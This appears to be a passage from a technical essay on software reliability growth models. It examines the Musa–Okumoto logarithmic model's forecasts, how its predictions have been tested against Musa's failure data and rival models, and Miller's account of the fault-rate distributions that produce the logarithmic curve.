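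Their example is a program that failed 98 times in 11.03 hours of execution, spread over 73 days. The first four failures came after gaps of 3, 30, 113 and 81 seconds, while the last two came after 21 and 30 minutes. They fitted the basic model by maximum likelihood and printed these results:

| | Lower 95% limit | Most likely | Upper 95% limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total failures, ν0 | 101 | 105 | 115 |
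| Initial intensity, λ0 (per hour) | 9.9 | 13.0 | 16.2 |
| Present intensity (per hour) | 0.47 | 0.85 | 1.47 |
| Further failures before the objective | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Further hours before the objective | 1.97 | 4.93 | 10.2 |

Musa and Ackerman conclude with 95 per cent certainty that the present intensity is at most 1.47 failures per hour, and that the program will reach its objective within 10.2 hours. They also convert the hours into working days to project a completion date.

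The stated objective of 0.05 failures per hour must be a mistake. On the fitted curve, the intensity would still be about 0.46 per hour after another 4.93 hours, and reaching 0.05 would take about 23 hours. An objective of 0.5 fits the printed forecast much better.

The limits in the table also assume that the basic model is right. They allow for chance variation in 98 failures but not for the possibility that the intensity follows a different curve. The logarithmic model would give different limits, which might not overlap with these.

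The example includes what Musa and Ackerman call testing compression. Users repeat the same operations many times, and repeating an input that has already worked is unlikely to reveal a new fault. Testers can therefore find failures sooner by limiting repetition. In the example this doubles the failure rate, a compression factor of 2, so the failure intensity in use is half that in testing. If the program in the earlier table had the same factor, a test intensity of 0.02 per hour would be enough for 0.01 in use. Under the logarithmic model, reaching 0.02 in testing would take 2,450 further hours, instead of the 4,950 needed to reach 0.01.

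An error in the compression factor carries over directly to the predicted intensity in use. Musa and Ackerman describe how Drake and Wolting estimated the factor for computer terminals at Hewlett-Packard, where engineers worked the terminals much harder than customers would and tried to make them fail. Drake and Wolting compared one terminal's test results with its first nine months in use and got a factor of 47,805. They applied it to a second terminal and predicted a failure rate of 1.41 per cent a year, compared with an observed rate of 1.58 per cent.

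A buyer can check a finished program without a growth model. Musa and Ackerman suggest running it on inputs drawn from the operational profile, without repairing it, and deciding after each failure whether to accept it, reject it or keep testing. In their example, the supplier promises 0.1 failures per hour. The buyer keeps testing after failures at 8 and 16 hours, and accepts the program after the third failure, which doesn't come until 62 hours.

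### Choosing the objective

An objective can be based on the reliability that users need. Stanko considers a weapon system that runs for 500 hours a year. For a 90 per cent chance of a year without failure, the failure intensity must be no more than 0.00021 per hour. A program that now fails once an hour would need about 85 more hours of testing to reach that level in the basic model with the parameters above, and about 237,000 hours, or 27 years on one processor, in the logarithmic model. If the testing would take too long, Stanko advises the test director to accept a lower goal, find more test time or change how the software is developed.

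Musa and Ackerman recommend the objective that minimises total cost, because further testing costs money but reduces the cost of failures in use. Under the logarithmic model this leads to a simple formula. Suppose an hour of testing costs c, a failure in use costs k, and all copies together will run for H hours without further repairs. Apart from a constant, and leaving out the cost of repairs, the total cost is c/(θλF) + kHλF. It is lowest when

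λF = √(c/(θkH))

If c is 100 dollars, k is 1,000 dollars, H is 50,000 hours and θ is 0.02, the best objective is 0.01 failures per hour. Reaching it takes 4,950 hours of testing, which cost 495,000 dollars, and the 500 failures expected in use cost 500,000 dollars. With the same costs and the basic model's parameters from the table, the best objective would be 0.00002 failures per hour, which would take only 108 hours to reach.

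This calculation treats the parameters as known. Soyer's *Software Reliability* (2010) reviews methods that also allow for uncertainty about them. Dalal and Mallows developed one of the first in 1986. The calculations become hard if the team can reconsider whether to stop after every stage of testing, since the value of continuing depends on all the decisions that might follow.

### Earlier releases and expert judgment

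A team that has recorded few failures can use data from other projects. In an AT&T study that Musa and Ackerman report, Christenson used the logarithmic model to predict the failures of telephone switching software. Programmers updated the software regularly and tended to fix faults in the most heavily used parts first, as the model assumes. Christenson fitted the model to customers' problem reports and found that θ was practically the same from one release to the next. For a new release he could therefore keep the old θ, which matters more than λ0 in the long run, and estimate only λ0, using data from 13 weeks of trial use. Over two years of use, the predicted failure intensity for the first release was never more than 13 per cent above the actual intensity. For the second release, it was 5 per cent too high after one year.

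Campodónico and Singpurwalla (1994), in *A Bayesian analysis of the logarithmic-Poisson execution time model*, developed a formal way to use such outside knowledge. A Bayesian analysis represents the analyst's beliefs about the parameters as a probability distribution, which is updated with each new failure. Campodónico and Singpurwalla treat an expert's opinion, or other researchers' published results, as another piece of data. The analyst judges how likely the expert would be to give this opinion under different parameter values, and combines that judgment with the record of failures. An opinion from an expert who is often wrong then counts for less. The calculations were demanding for computers of the time, but Campodónico and Singpurwalla programmed them for a personal computer and tried them on real test data.

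Few engineers could give a value for θ, but they may have an idea of how many failures to expect. Campodonico and Singpurwalla's *Inference and Predictions from Poisson Point-Processes Incorporating Expert Knowledge* (1995) extended the approach to Poisson processes in general, using expert knowledge of the mean value function. In the logarithmic model, two points on this function determine both parameters. An engineer who expects 55 failures in the first 10 hours and 152 in the first 100 has in effect chosen λ0 = 10 and θ = 0.02.

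An expert's opinion carries the most weight when there are few failures. Suppose that, before the test with eight failures, an engineer assumes that the program will either fail at a constant 0.4 times an hour or follow the logarithmic curve with λ0 = 1.67 and θ = 0.30. The engineer doubts that the repairs will work and gives the constant rate a probability of 80 per cent. The eight failures are about seven times as probable under the logarithmic curve as under the constant rate, which raises the curve's probability from 20 per cent to 64 per cent. An engineer who had started at 50 per cent would now be at about 87 per cent. With 80 failures in the same pattern, and both candidate rates ten times as high, the ratio would be about 280 million instead of seven, and both engineers would be practically certain that the program was improving.

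## How well the model fitted Musa's project data

A test team that had recorded only eight failures could not decide whether to test for another 17 hours or another 312. Musa collected much longer records, and researchers still use them to compare reliability models.

### Musa's records

Musa released his data in 1979 through the Rome Air Development Center, a US Air Force laboratory. Argonne National Laboratory's *Quantitative Software Reliability Analysis of Computer Codes Relevant to Nuclear Safety* (1981) reprints 16 data sets, with 2,831 failures in all. The systems range from military applications to real-time command and control. System 6, the smallest program with a stated size, had 5,700 instructions and failed 73 times. System 5, which had 275 programmers, failed 831 times. Eight of the sets come from system testing, one from testing part of a system, and seven from programs in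 operation.

Each set lists the execution time, in seconds, between successive failures. Musa did not count a failure again if it recurred before programmers had corrected the fault, but he did count new failures caused by repairs.

System 1 had 21,700 instructions and nine programmers, and it failed 136 times during system testing. The first 16 failures occurred over 20 days but in less than 18 minutes of execution time. The 136th came on day 92, after 24.6 hours of execution. Two more failures followed in operational testing.

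### Fitting the past and predicting the future

Musa and Ackerman's example uses data from System 1 before testing had finished, when the program had failed 98 times in 11.03 hours. Their forecast can therefore be checked against the rest of the System 1 record. The basic model gave a most likely total of 105 failures, with an upper 95 per cent limit of 115, but the program passed 115 failures less than four hours later.

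Fitting the logarithmic model to the same 98 failures gives λ0 = 44 per hour and θ = 0.027. The table compares both fitted curves with the actual count.

| Execution time (hours) | Actual failures | Basic model | Logarithmic model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8 | 50 | 53 | 54 |
| 5.7 | 80 | 79 | 76 |
| 11.0 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| 16.0 | 122 | 103 | 111 |
| 24.6 | 136 | 105 | 126 |

The basic model is slightly closer to the recorded data than the logarithmic model at the 50th and 80th failures. Both curves match the data at 11 hours because maximum likelihood estimation forces them to. A test manager looking at the fit up to that point would have seen no reason to avoid the basic model.

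Between 11.0 and 24.6 hours, the basic model predicted 7 more failures and the logarithmic model predicted 28, but 38 occurred. Both predictions were too low, but the logarithmic model's error was 10 failures, about a third of the basic model's 31. An error of 10 is about twice the standard deviation of a Poisson count with a mean of 28.

Musa fitted the basic model again when testing ended. His printout in *Software Reliability Modeling* gives a 50 per cent range of 138 to 148 total failures, well above the earlier upper limit of 115.

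### Checking a series of predictions

One accurate forecast from one record could be luck, so a better test is to repeat the forecast after every failure, fitting each model only to the data available at the time. Musa and Okumoto reported in 1984 that their model predicted failures at least as well as existing models and was simpler than any of similar accuracy. That year they also joined Littlewood and Anthony Iannino in proposing criteria for comparing models. Littlewood's group checked predictions using several methods that work for any model that gives probabilities, and researchers have since applied these methods to driverless cars.

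The u-plot shows whether a model's stated probabilities are right on average. Suppose that a model predicts an average wait of 10 hours before each of five failures, and the waits turn out to be 1, 2, 4, 5 and 12 hours. For each wait, one calculates the probability the model had given to a failure at least that soon:

| Actual wait (hours) | Stated probability of failing that soon |
| --- | --- |
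| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 5 | 39% |
| 12 | 70% |

If the model is right, these values should spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent over a long series. Here four of the five are below 40 per cent, which suggests that failures come sooner than the model predicts.

The u-plot graphs the share of values at or below each level. A perfect model's plot follows the diagonal, so the greatest vertical distance from the diagonal measures the error. In the example, 80 per cent of the values are at or below 39 per cent, so the distance is 0.41. With only five predictions, a distance that large would occur by chance more than one time in five.

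A model that is too optimistic early in testing and too pessimistic later can still have a good u-plot, because the errors cancel. Littlewood's group therefore also used the y-plot, which keeps the predictions in order and shows such trends.

Neither plot compares models directly, so the group used the prequential likelihood ratio, an idea of the statistician Philip Dawid. A model's prequential likelihood is the product of the probability densities it had assigned, before each failure, to the wait that actually occurred. The ratio is one model's prequential likelihood divided by another's.

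Suppose a rival model predicts an average wait of 5 hours instead of 10. For a wait of t hours, the ratio in its favour is

(1/5)exp(−t/5) / [(1/10)exp(−t/10)] = 2 exp(−t/10)

The 1-hour wait favours the rival by 1.8 to 1, while the 12-hour wait favours the original model by 1.7 to 1. All five waits together favour the rival by 2.9 to 1. Unlike a comparison of fits, this result can't be improved by adjusting a model's parameters after the waits are known.

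Douglas Miller, another statistician, constructed a predictor to show why the plots are not enough. It used only the last two waits, so its forecasts varied wildly. Chan (1986), in *Software reliability prediction*, applied it to System 1. The distance on its u-plot was 0.076, slightly better than the logarithmic model's 0.081, and its y-plot was also good, but its prequential likelihood was about six trillion times lower.

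### The logarithmic model against eight others

Chan, a doctoral student of Littlewood's, tested nine models on six of Musa's data sets and one from British Aerospace. Each model predicted the wait for the next failure, and Chan then added that failure to the data and estimated the parameters again.

The following table gives the prequential likelihood ratios derived from Chan's scores. The Goel–Okumoto model has the same curve as Musa's basic model, so the third column compares the logarithmic curve with the exponential one.

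| Data set | Predictions scored | Logarithmic model against Goel–Okumoto | Best of the nine models | Best model against logarithmic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System 1 | 86 | 1,300 to 1 | Logarithmic | – |
| System 2 | 31 | 81 to 1 | Logarithmic | – |
| System 3 | 18 | 6,000 to 1 | Logarithmic | – |
| System 4 | 30 | 1 to 23 | Keiller–Littlewood | 29,000 to 1 |
| System 6 | 38 | 2.2 to 1 | Littlewood–Verrall | 9 million to 1 |
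| SS3 | 173 | 1 to 2.7 | Littlewood–Verrall | 10¹⁶ to 1 |
| British Aerospace | 112 | 1.2 to 1 | Bayesian Jelinski–Moranda | 1.5 to 1 |

The logarithmic model beat Goel–Okumoto on five of the seven data sets and ranked first among the nine models on three. On the British Aerospace data, most of the models performed almost equally well. The very large ratios build up over many predictions, so they can come from small differences per prediction. On SS3, the probability density that the Littlewood–Verrall model gave the observed waits was, on average, only 1.24 times the logarithmic model's per prediction.

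The plots help explain why the model compared badly with others on some data sets. On System 4 its u-plot was good but its y-plot was poor, so it had missed the trend. On System 6 and SS3 it failed both the u-plot and y-plot checks at the 1 per cent level.

On System 6 and SS3, only the Littlewood–Verrall and Keiller–Littlewood models did much better than the rest. Both treat the failure rate after each repair as random, so a repair can leave the program worse than before. This randomness makes very short and very long times between failures more common than in a Poisson model with a smoothly falling intensity, which may explain the two models' success. Littlewood helped to devise both models and supervised the thesis, but the scoring rule was the same for all nine models.

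It would have been hard to predict where the logarithmic model would do worse than other models. System 4 resembles Systems 1 to 3 in size, number of programmers and stage of testing. System 6 was a small program in subsystem testing, and the SS3 data came from a program in operation. Chan concluded that nobody can pick the best model from a description of the software, and recommended running several at once and trusting whichever has predicted best so far on that program.

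The estimation method also affects the results. On Systems 3 and 4, the Jelinski–Moranda model fitted by maximum likelihood had a prequential likelihood of zero, because at some point its estimates again implied that no faults remained, and then another failure occurred. The Bayesian version also assumes a finite number of faults, but its prequential likelihood on System 4 was almost 7,000 times that of the logarithmic model. The logarithmic model's poorer result there is therefore not evidence for or against a finite number of faults. Chan fitted the logarithmic model by maximum likelihood too, and a Bayesian version might have done better.

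Chan's results for another of Littlewood's models show how little the data reveal about a ceiling. This model assumes a finite number of faults of unequal size, and it approaches the logarithmic model as that number grows without limit. On System 1, the 89th failure raised the estimated number of faults from 97 to 285,547. The estimate was back to 98 after the 93rd failure, and after the 103rd it reached 10 million, the most that Chan's program allowed.

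The logarithmic model was at least easy to fit. Chan's program evaluated its likelihood only 10 to 13 times per prediction on average, while Littlewood's model required 47 to 237 evaluations of the likelihood or its slope. This difference mattered on the personal computers of 1986.

### Recalibration

If a model has been consistently wrong in the same way, its past errors can help correct its next prediction. Keiller and Littlewood proposed using the u-plot for this in 1984.

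In the example with five waits, the model gives a 39 per cent chance of failure within 5 hours. Four of the five past values were at or below 39 per cent, so the method divides four by one more than the number of past predictions and replaces the model's figure with 4/6, or 67 per cent. For probabilities between the past values, the method joins the points with straight lines.

Recalibration greatly improved the logarithmic model's u-plots that had been worst. On System 6, the u-plot's distance from the diagonal fell from 0.28 to 0.06. The prequential likelihood rose by a factor of 54 on System 6 and about 10¹⁴ on SS3, but on the other five sets it fell by a factor of more than 1,000.

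Chan traced the losses to the straight lines. The slope of the correction changes abruptly at each past value, which adds noise to the predicted densities. Replacing the lines with a smooth curve removed this noise, and the corrected predictions were at least as good as before. Brocklehurst, Chan and colleagues (1990) returned to the subject in *Recalibrating Software Reliability Models*.

Even with the original correction, the logarithmic model still performed worse than the uncorrected Littlewood–Verrall model on System 6 and SS3. Recalibration can remove a steady bias but can't correct for a trend that the model has missed.

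### Other tests

Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models*, compared ten models on 18 records of times between failures, half of them Musa's. The logarithmic model was not among the ten, but accuracy varied from one record to another and no model was reliable on all of them, which supports Chan's conclusion. Abdel-ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986), in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, advised users to choose a model for each application instead of looking for one that is best in general.

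These tests mostly concern the next failure, but a manager setting a release date needs predictions much further ahead. Malaiya, Karunanithi and Verma (1992), in *Predictability of software-reliability models*, measured long-range accuracy on data from large and small projects. They used the average size of the errors in a model's predictions throughout testing, and the average bias, which shows whether the model tends to predict too many faults or too few. If three predictions are 20 per cent too low, 10 per cent too low and 10 per cent too high, the average error is 13 per cent and the average bias is −7 per cent.

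By this kind of measure, the forecasts made at the 98th failure of System 1 were 7 per cent too low for the logarithmic model and 23 per cent too low for the basic model. Malaiya and his colleagues found that the logarithmic model predicted well on most of their data sets. *Reliability Measurement* (1992), by Sheldon, Kavi and colleagues, describes this work as a comparison of five models in which some did better than others in some cases.

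Christenson's accurate forecasts for AT&T are a different kind of test because they covered up to two years of use. The software was also far larger than System 1. AT&T's big switching systems had several million lines of code, according to *Using Software Reliability Models to Predict Field Failure Rates in Electronic Switching* (1988). But a good result on two releases of one product is little evidence of how well the model would work on other software.

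Stanko chose the basic and logarithmic models for the Air Force after comparing published models on seven criteria, including predictive validity and the quality of their assumptions. His own data provide weaker evidence because he had to assign some failure times at random.

### How good the evidence is

Three of Musa's 16 data sets come from the same software running in slightly different environments, so the collection is less varied than 16 sets from different programs would be. Argonne's table gives no program size for the sets whose names begin with SS, and several sets cover only part of a phase. In System 5, developers changed about 21 per cent of the source code after the 288th failure, although the models assume that a program changes only through repairs. The record for System 1 includes three waits of zero seconds.

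People also disagree about what to count as a software error. Argonne reports a project outside Musa's collection in which four attempts to separate software errors from other problem reports gave totals of 1,138, 1,483, 2,707 and 2,362. The same model might look quite different depending on which count it was fitted to.

The logarithmic model's best results come from data that Musa had collected years before he and Okumoto proposed it, and they almost certainly had those data in mind when they chose the curve. Chan's comparison includes only one data set from outside Musa's collection, from British Aerospace, and on that set the model performed about as well as its rivals.

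Derek Jones, who studies evidence in software engineering, thinks researchers still have too little data to rank the models. In *Good enough reliability models*, published on Shape of Code in 2024, he wrote that nearly all the data behind the models come from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s. He complains that researchers keep fitting slightly modified models to the same few tiny data sets. He counts 18 models in the 1987 textbook by Musa, Iannino and Okumoto, and 16 in a 2021 paper.

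The original source has also become hard to find. Jones (2024), in *Musa's report "Software Reliability Data"*, asked a system safety mailing list for a copy of the 1979 report. He had searched without success, although many early papers cite the report and some reprint parts of its data.

In a 1992 article by Sheldon and colleagues, Ralph Brettschneider of Motorola said that bad results come from bad data. He considered confidence intervals almost worthless, because a realistic one would have to include so many sources of variation that it would be too wide to use. William Everett of Bell Laboratories had seen setbacks in applying the methods, but none that he could trace to a major deficiency in the theory.

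Musa had defended the execution-time approach on similar practical grounds before the logarithmic model appeared. He wrote in *Software Reliability Modeling* that he and others had tested his earlier model on more than 20 systems, and that most users thought the benefits outweighed the cost of collecting data and doing the calculations. He rated the model's accuracy as good for a program's present reliability and fair for its future reliability.

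## What kind of program would fail without limit: Miller's answer of 1985

The logarithmic model puts no upper limit on the expected number of failures, but every program has a finite number of instructions. Predictive tests can't resolve this conflict, because a curve may forecast well for years and still be wrong over unlimited time. Douglas Miller, the statistician whose erratic predictor Chan had tested, worked out which faults a program must contain for its failures to follow a given curve. He published this work in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth* (1985), and a journal version followed in 1986. For the logarithmic curve, the program must contain an infinite number of faults, nearly all of them so small that together they hardly affect the failure rate.

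### Failure intensity as a sum over faults

In Miller's framework each fault has its own fault rate, r. The fault causes failures at random at that rate, independently of the other faults, and programmers remove it for good after its first failure. The wait for that failure follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that the fault is still in the program after execution time τ is exp(−rτ). A fault adds r to the failure intensity for as long as it remains, which makes its average contribution r exp(−rτ). Adding up all the faults gives

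λ(τ) = Σ r exp(−rτ)

μ(τ) = Σ (1 − exp(−rτ))

The invoicing program described earlier has three faults, with rates of 9, 0.9 and 0.09 failures per hour, so it starts at 9.99 failures per hour. After one hour, the printing fault is almost certainly gone and contributes 0.001 failures per hour on average. The correction fault contributes 0.37 and the cancellation fault 0.08, for a total of 0.45. If all faults had the same rate, the sum would be a single exponential, which is the basic model's curve.

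Each fault can cause only one failure here, so an unlimited number of failures requires an unlimited number of faults.

Miller presents the assumptions as approximations. Assuming an exponential wait is reasonable if a small proportion of inputs triggers the fault and users supply inputs at random, but the assumption can fail if the inputs change systematically. Faults can also interact. Gerard Migneault of NASA observed programs in which two faults together caused failures at a higher rate than the sum of their separate rates.

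A failure intensity that is a sum of decaying exponentials always falls, the fall always slows down, and the signs of all further derivatives keep alternating. Mathematicians call such a function completely monotone. No collection of faults could produce the curve 1/(τ² + 2τ + 2), for example, because its fourth derivative is negative at first, even though it looks like a plausible failure intensity. Miller proved that, conversely, any completely monotone intensity that tends to zero can arise from some collection of faults, provided that the expected number of failures in a finite time is finite. The logarithmic model's curve meets these conditions, and only one distribution of fault rates produces it.

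### The faults behind the logarithmic curve

With very many faults, it is easier to work with a density n(r), defined so that the expected number of faults with rates between r and r + dr is n(r)dr. The density for the logarithmic model is

n(r) = (1/θ)·(1/r)·exp(−r/(λ0θ))

Putting this into the formula for λ turns the sum into an integral over all rates from zero to infinity. The factors r and 1/r cancel, and the two exponentials combine:

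λ(τ) = (1/θ) ∫ exp(−r(τ + 1/(λ0θ))) dr

The integral of exp(−rc) over this range is 1/c, so

λ(τ) = (1/θ)/(τ + 1/(λ0θ)) = λ0/(1 + λ0θτ)

This is the failure intensity that Musa and Okumoto derived in 1984 from their assumption of exponential decline. At τ = 0 it equals λ0, so the faults' rates add up to λ0. But the number of faults is infinite, because the area under 1/r grows without limit as r approaches zero.

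In the running example, with λ0 = 10 per hour and θ = 0.02, the density is (50/r)exp(−5r). The table divides the faults into bands that each span a factor of ten in r.

| Fault rate (failures per hour) | Expected number of faults | Contribution to initial failure intensity (per hour) | Expected faults left after 1,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.1 | 28 | 6.07 | practically 0 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 95 | 3.45 | practically 0 |
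| 0.001 to 0.01 | 113 | 0.44 | 11 |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 115 | 0.045 | 80 |
| 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 115 | 0.0045 | 111 |
| 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 115 | 0.00045 | 115 |
| Each lower tenfold band | 115 | a tenth of the band above | practically all |

The roughly 123 faults with the highest failure rates account for 95 per cent of the initial failure intensity. Below them, each tenfold range of failure rates contains about (ln 10)/θ, or 115, faults. Each tenfold increase in execution time also adds 115 expected failures, because it exposes roughly the faults in one more range. By 1,000 hours the faults with high failure rates are gone, and more than half of the remaining 0.05 failures per hour comes from about 80 faults that would each cause a failure only once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours.

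### On the border between finite and infinite totals

Miller showed that several well-known models differ only in how the number of faults changes from one band to the next. They all belong to a family with the density

n(r) = γ·r^(α−1)·exp(−βr)

where γ and β are positive and α is greater than −1. In the long run, the failure intensity falls in proportion to 1/τ^(α+1). The logarithmic model is the case α = 0, with γ = 1/θ and β = 1/(λ0θ).

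| α | Faults in the next lower tenfold band of small rates | Long-run failure intensity | Expected total failures | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Towards infinity, with β growing in proportion | all faults have the same rate | falls exponentially | finite | Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto |
| 1 | a tenth as many | falls as 1/τ² | finite | a case of Littlewood's model with unequal faults |
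| 0 | equally many | falls as 1/τ | infinite | logarithmic |
| −0.5 | 3.2 times as many | falls as 1/√τ | infinite | a power-law model |
| Towards −1 | ten times as many | constant | infinite | no reliability growth |

The total is finite when α is above zero and infinite otherwise. The logarithmic model has α = 0, so its total is infinite, but it would be finite if small faults were even slightly scarcer.

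At α = −1 the rates would follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word in a text occurs half as often as the first, the third one-third as often, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so a program with these fault rates would have an infinite failure intensity from the start. Miller therefore excludes this case and reaches the bottom row of the table only as a limit.

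### Fault rates measured by repeated debugging

Programmers normally debug a program only once, and the resulting failure record depends on both the fault rates and chance. To measure the rates, someone has to put the faults back and debug the program again.

Phyllis Nagel and James Skrivan of Boeing did this for NASA and reported the results in *Repetitive Run Experimentation and Modeling* (1982). They found that the rates of individual faults varied widely, and concluded that this invalidated many popular models. In *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* (2018), Derek Jones picked their report as the one to read on software faults, partly because other researchers had repeated the work, which is very rare in software engineering.

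Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984) describe the second round in *Additional Investigations into Modeling with Replicated Experiments*. Programmers wrote programs to fixed specifications. A computer ran each program on random inputs and compared the results with those of an established program. After each failure the experimenters corrected the fault and continued, until they reached a limit on the number of inputs or a fault too costly to fix. They repeated this 50 times for each program, restoring all the original faults and using new inputs each time. To estimate a fault's rate, they divided the number of runs in which it appeared by the total number of executions for which it had been present.

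One of the programs, for earth-satellite calculations, had 15 known faults. Its author had more than 20 years' experience and wrote it in assembly language. The most frequent fault caused a failure in 47 per cent of executions. The three rarest appeared in one run each, which gives an estimated rate of four failures per million executions, less than a hundred-thousandth of the highest rate. Grouped by failures per execution into tenfold bands, from 0.1 and above down to between one and ten per million, the faults number 2, 1, 2, 4, 2 and 4. These numbers are small and the lowest rates are rough estimates, but the faults are spread fairly evenly over the bands, as the logarithmic model requires.

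Nagel and her colleagues also plotted the logarithm of each program's failure rate, averaged over the 50 runs, against the number of faults corrected. The points lay nearly on a straight line, as the fourth assumption of the logarithmic model predicts. For the satellite program, the failure rate fell from 0.70 per execution to 0.00033 after seven corrections. The second correction cut the rate tenfold and the third by less than half, but on average each correction removed about two-thirds of the remaining rate, so θ was about 1.1. Miller's density with this θ gives 2.1 faults per tenfold band of small rates, and the experiment's average was 2.5.

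Four programmers with different amounts of experience worked on a missile-tracking problem. The most experienced programmer's code started with a much lower failure rate, but the slope of the line was similar for all four. In terms of the model, experience affected λ0 much more than θ. Christenson similarly found at AT&T that θ hardly changed from one release to the next.

The rates depended on the operational profile, as they should. When the experimenters reran a satellite program with more of its inputs near the equator, one fault's rate fell from 0.081 to 0.013 per execution, but the overall pattern of decline stayed much the same.

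Not every program had a long tail of small faults. Two programmers solved a problem about grouping points into clusters, and each of their programs had one fault that appeared in all 50 runs. After correcting these faults, the experimenters ran one program another 25,000 times and the other 22,000 times without a failure. Any remaining faults must have been very rare, and there may have been none.

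Dunham and Pierce (1985), in *An Experiment in Software Reliability*, tested radar-tracking programs at another laboratory for NASA. They too found very unequal faults and an approximately straight line. Miller thought these experiments gave reason to expect the logarithmic model to work well in many cases.

### Evidence from IBM and Siemens

The programs in these experiments were small, but in 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of how often design errors in the company's software products caused failures. According to Miller, Adams reports a pattern that R. W. Phillips had noticed: the number of errors with a given rate was proportional to an inverse power of that rate. In Miller's family this means that α lies between −1 and 0, so each lower band of rates contains more faults than the one above it. If α were −0.5, ten times as much testing would cut the failure intensity by a factor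 of only 3.2, whereas the logarithmic model predicts a factor of ten. The logarithmic model would therefore be too optimistic for products like these.

Miller did not choose between the patterns. He suggested that different types of software might have characteristic patterns, which researchers could identify with many more experiments and more data from programs in use.

Engineers at the communication networks department of Siemens found a pattern closer to Nagel's. In several older projects, each fault's failure rate was roughly a constant fraction d of the next larger rate, with d between 0.92 and 0.96. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (Wagner and Fischer, 2016) builds a model on this observation. If the ratio is constant, every tenfold range of rates contains the same number of faults, about 28 if d is 0.92 and about 56 if it is 0.96. The long-run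 failure intensity is then almost the same as in a logarithmic model with θ = ln(1/d), which is between 0.04 and 0.08 for these projects.

They compared their model with four others, including the logarithmic one, on three records from a US Defense Department data centre and two from Siemens. At least one other model did better on each project, but theirs was more consistent. The Littlewood–Verrall model predicted very accurately on most of the records, but its predictions for one Siemens project were too inaccurate to include in the comparison.

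Wagner and Fischer take this as support for the geometric pattern. The support is indirect, because they tested predicted numbers of failures, not the rates of individual faults. They also describe the logarithmic model as assuming that all faults are equally likely to cause a failure, whereas Miller's derivation requires the faults to be extremely unequal.

### Why failure records cannot settle the question

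Wagner and Fischer assume an infinite number of faults because repairs and updates can introduce new ones, but they have to set an upper limit to calculate anything. Such a limit makes almost no difference in the running example.

Suppose one removes every fault that would cause less than one failure per million hours. This takes away an infinite number of faults and leaves about 580. The failure intensity at any time τ is then the original one multiplied by

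exp(−(τ + 5)/1,000,000)

Over the first 1,000 hours, the expected number of failures falls by about 0.05, out of 265. The actual count varies by about 16 by chance, so nobody could detect the change.

| Execution time (hours) | Expected failures, all faults | Expected failures, about 580 faults | Chance variation (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 265.2 | 265.1 | 16 |
| 100,000 | 495 | 490 | 22 |
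| 1,000,000 | 610 | 570 | 25 |

Even after a million hours, or 114 years on one processor, the difference is less than twice the standard deviation. Ten thousand copies running continuously would reach a million hours in about four days, so for widely used software this limit might soon become noticeable. Lowering the limit to keep every fault that causes at least one failure per billion hours leaves about 930 faults, and the two curves then stay close about a thousand times as long, so the lower limit would not soon become noticeable.

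Miller proved a theorem that applies to any infinite list of fault rates with a finite sum. If a program has only the first k faults on the list, the probabilities of all patterns of failures over a finite period approach those for the full list as k increases. A program with a large but finite number of faults can therefore behave almost exactly like one with infinitely many. Miller accordingly allows an infinite model to be read either as a description of physical reality or as a convenient approximation to a large finite number of faults.

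The theorem concerns faults removed from a list, but a slightly different density can also give a finite total. If α is 0.1 instead of 0, the model has a ceiling of 673 failures when both models start at 10 failures per hour and β is adjusted so that both give 265 expected failures in 1,000 hours. Over those 1,000 hours, the two expected counts differ by at most about 10, and the full record of failure times would typically favour the true model by only about 3 to 1.

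Miller concluded that there is "no sharp demarcation" between finite and infinite models when the data cover a finite period. If α is close to zero, the logarithmic model may even fit data generated by Littlewood's finite model better than that model does. This helps explain why Chan's estimates of the number of faults in System 1 were so unstable. Miller suggested treating the whole family as one model with three parameters, perhaps under the name "J-M-G-O-L-M-O-D-C", from the initials of its inventors.

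In a paper reprinted in Miller's *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (1991), Ariela Sofer and Miller dropped the formula, arguing that in general no parametric model of reliability growth is correct. Their method finds the completely monotone curve closest to the record, then calculates the highest and lowest ways the curve could continue.

For example, suppose the estimated intensity has fallen from 0.50 to 0.48 failures per hour over the last 10 hours. If the only requirements are that the intensity never rises and its fall never speeds up, it could stay at 0.48 forever, giving an unlimited number of further failures, or fall in a straight line to zero over another 240 hours, giving about 58. Conditions on higher derivatives narrow this range, but the record alone doesn't determine a single curve within it.

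Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, makes a related distinction between the shape of a fitted curve and what the data establish about the process behind it. The audit covers three other groups of models but not the logarithmic one. In one example, which uses 21 days of failures from an IBM program, a curve fitted to the first 14 days bends upwards throughout those days, which means that failures are becoming more frequent. Extended to 21 days, the same curve starts to flatten halfway through day 15. The flattening lies outside the period used for fitting, so the fitted data provide no direct evidence for it.

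Huynh also tested one method of inferring the true shape from a record. In 200 simulated histories where the correct answer was close to a borderline, the method gave a single number of bends only 22 times, and 11 of those answers were wrong. A fitted logarithmic curve has no upper limit. Whether the true curve also has none is even harder to infer, because that depends on what happens after any record ends.

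### A finite explanation of the logarithmic curve

A program with a modest number of faults might also follow the logarithmic curve for a different reason. Malaiya, von Mayrhauser and Srimani (1993), in *An Examination of Fault Exposure Ratio*, started from the number of faults remaining, N, and wrote the rate at which testers find them as

dN/dτ = −(K/TL)·N

Here TL is the time the processor would need to execute every instruction in the program once, and K, the fault exposure ratio, is the average number of failures per remaining fault in one such pass. If K is constant, this is the basic model. But in 13 systems that Musa and his colleagues had studied, the highest K was more than seven times the lowest.

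Malaiya and his colleagues identified two reasons why K might change during testing. The first is that testers find the easy faults first, so the remaining faults are harder to expose on average. If tests are random, K then falls roughly as 1/(1 + aτ), where a is a constant. The second is that testers don't choose tests at random, and when few faults are left, they look for situations that nobody has tried yet. In the extreme case, they find faults at a constant rate however few remain, which makes K proportional to 1/N.

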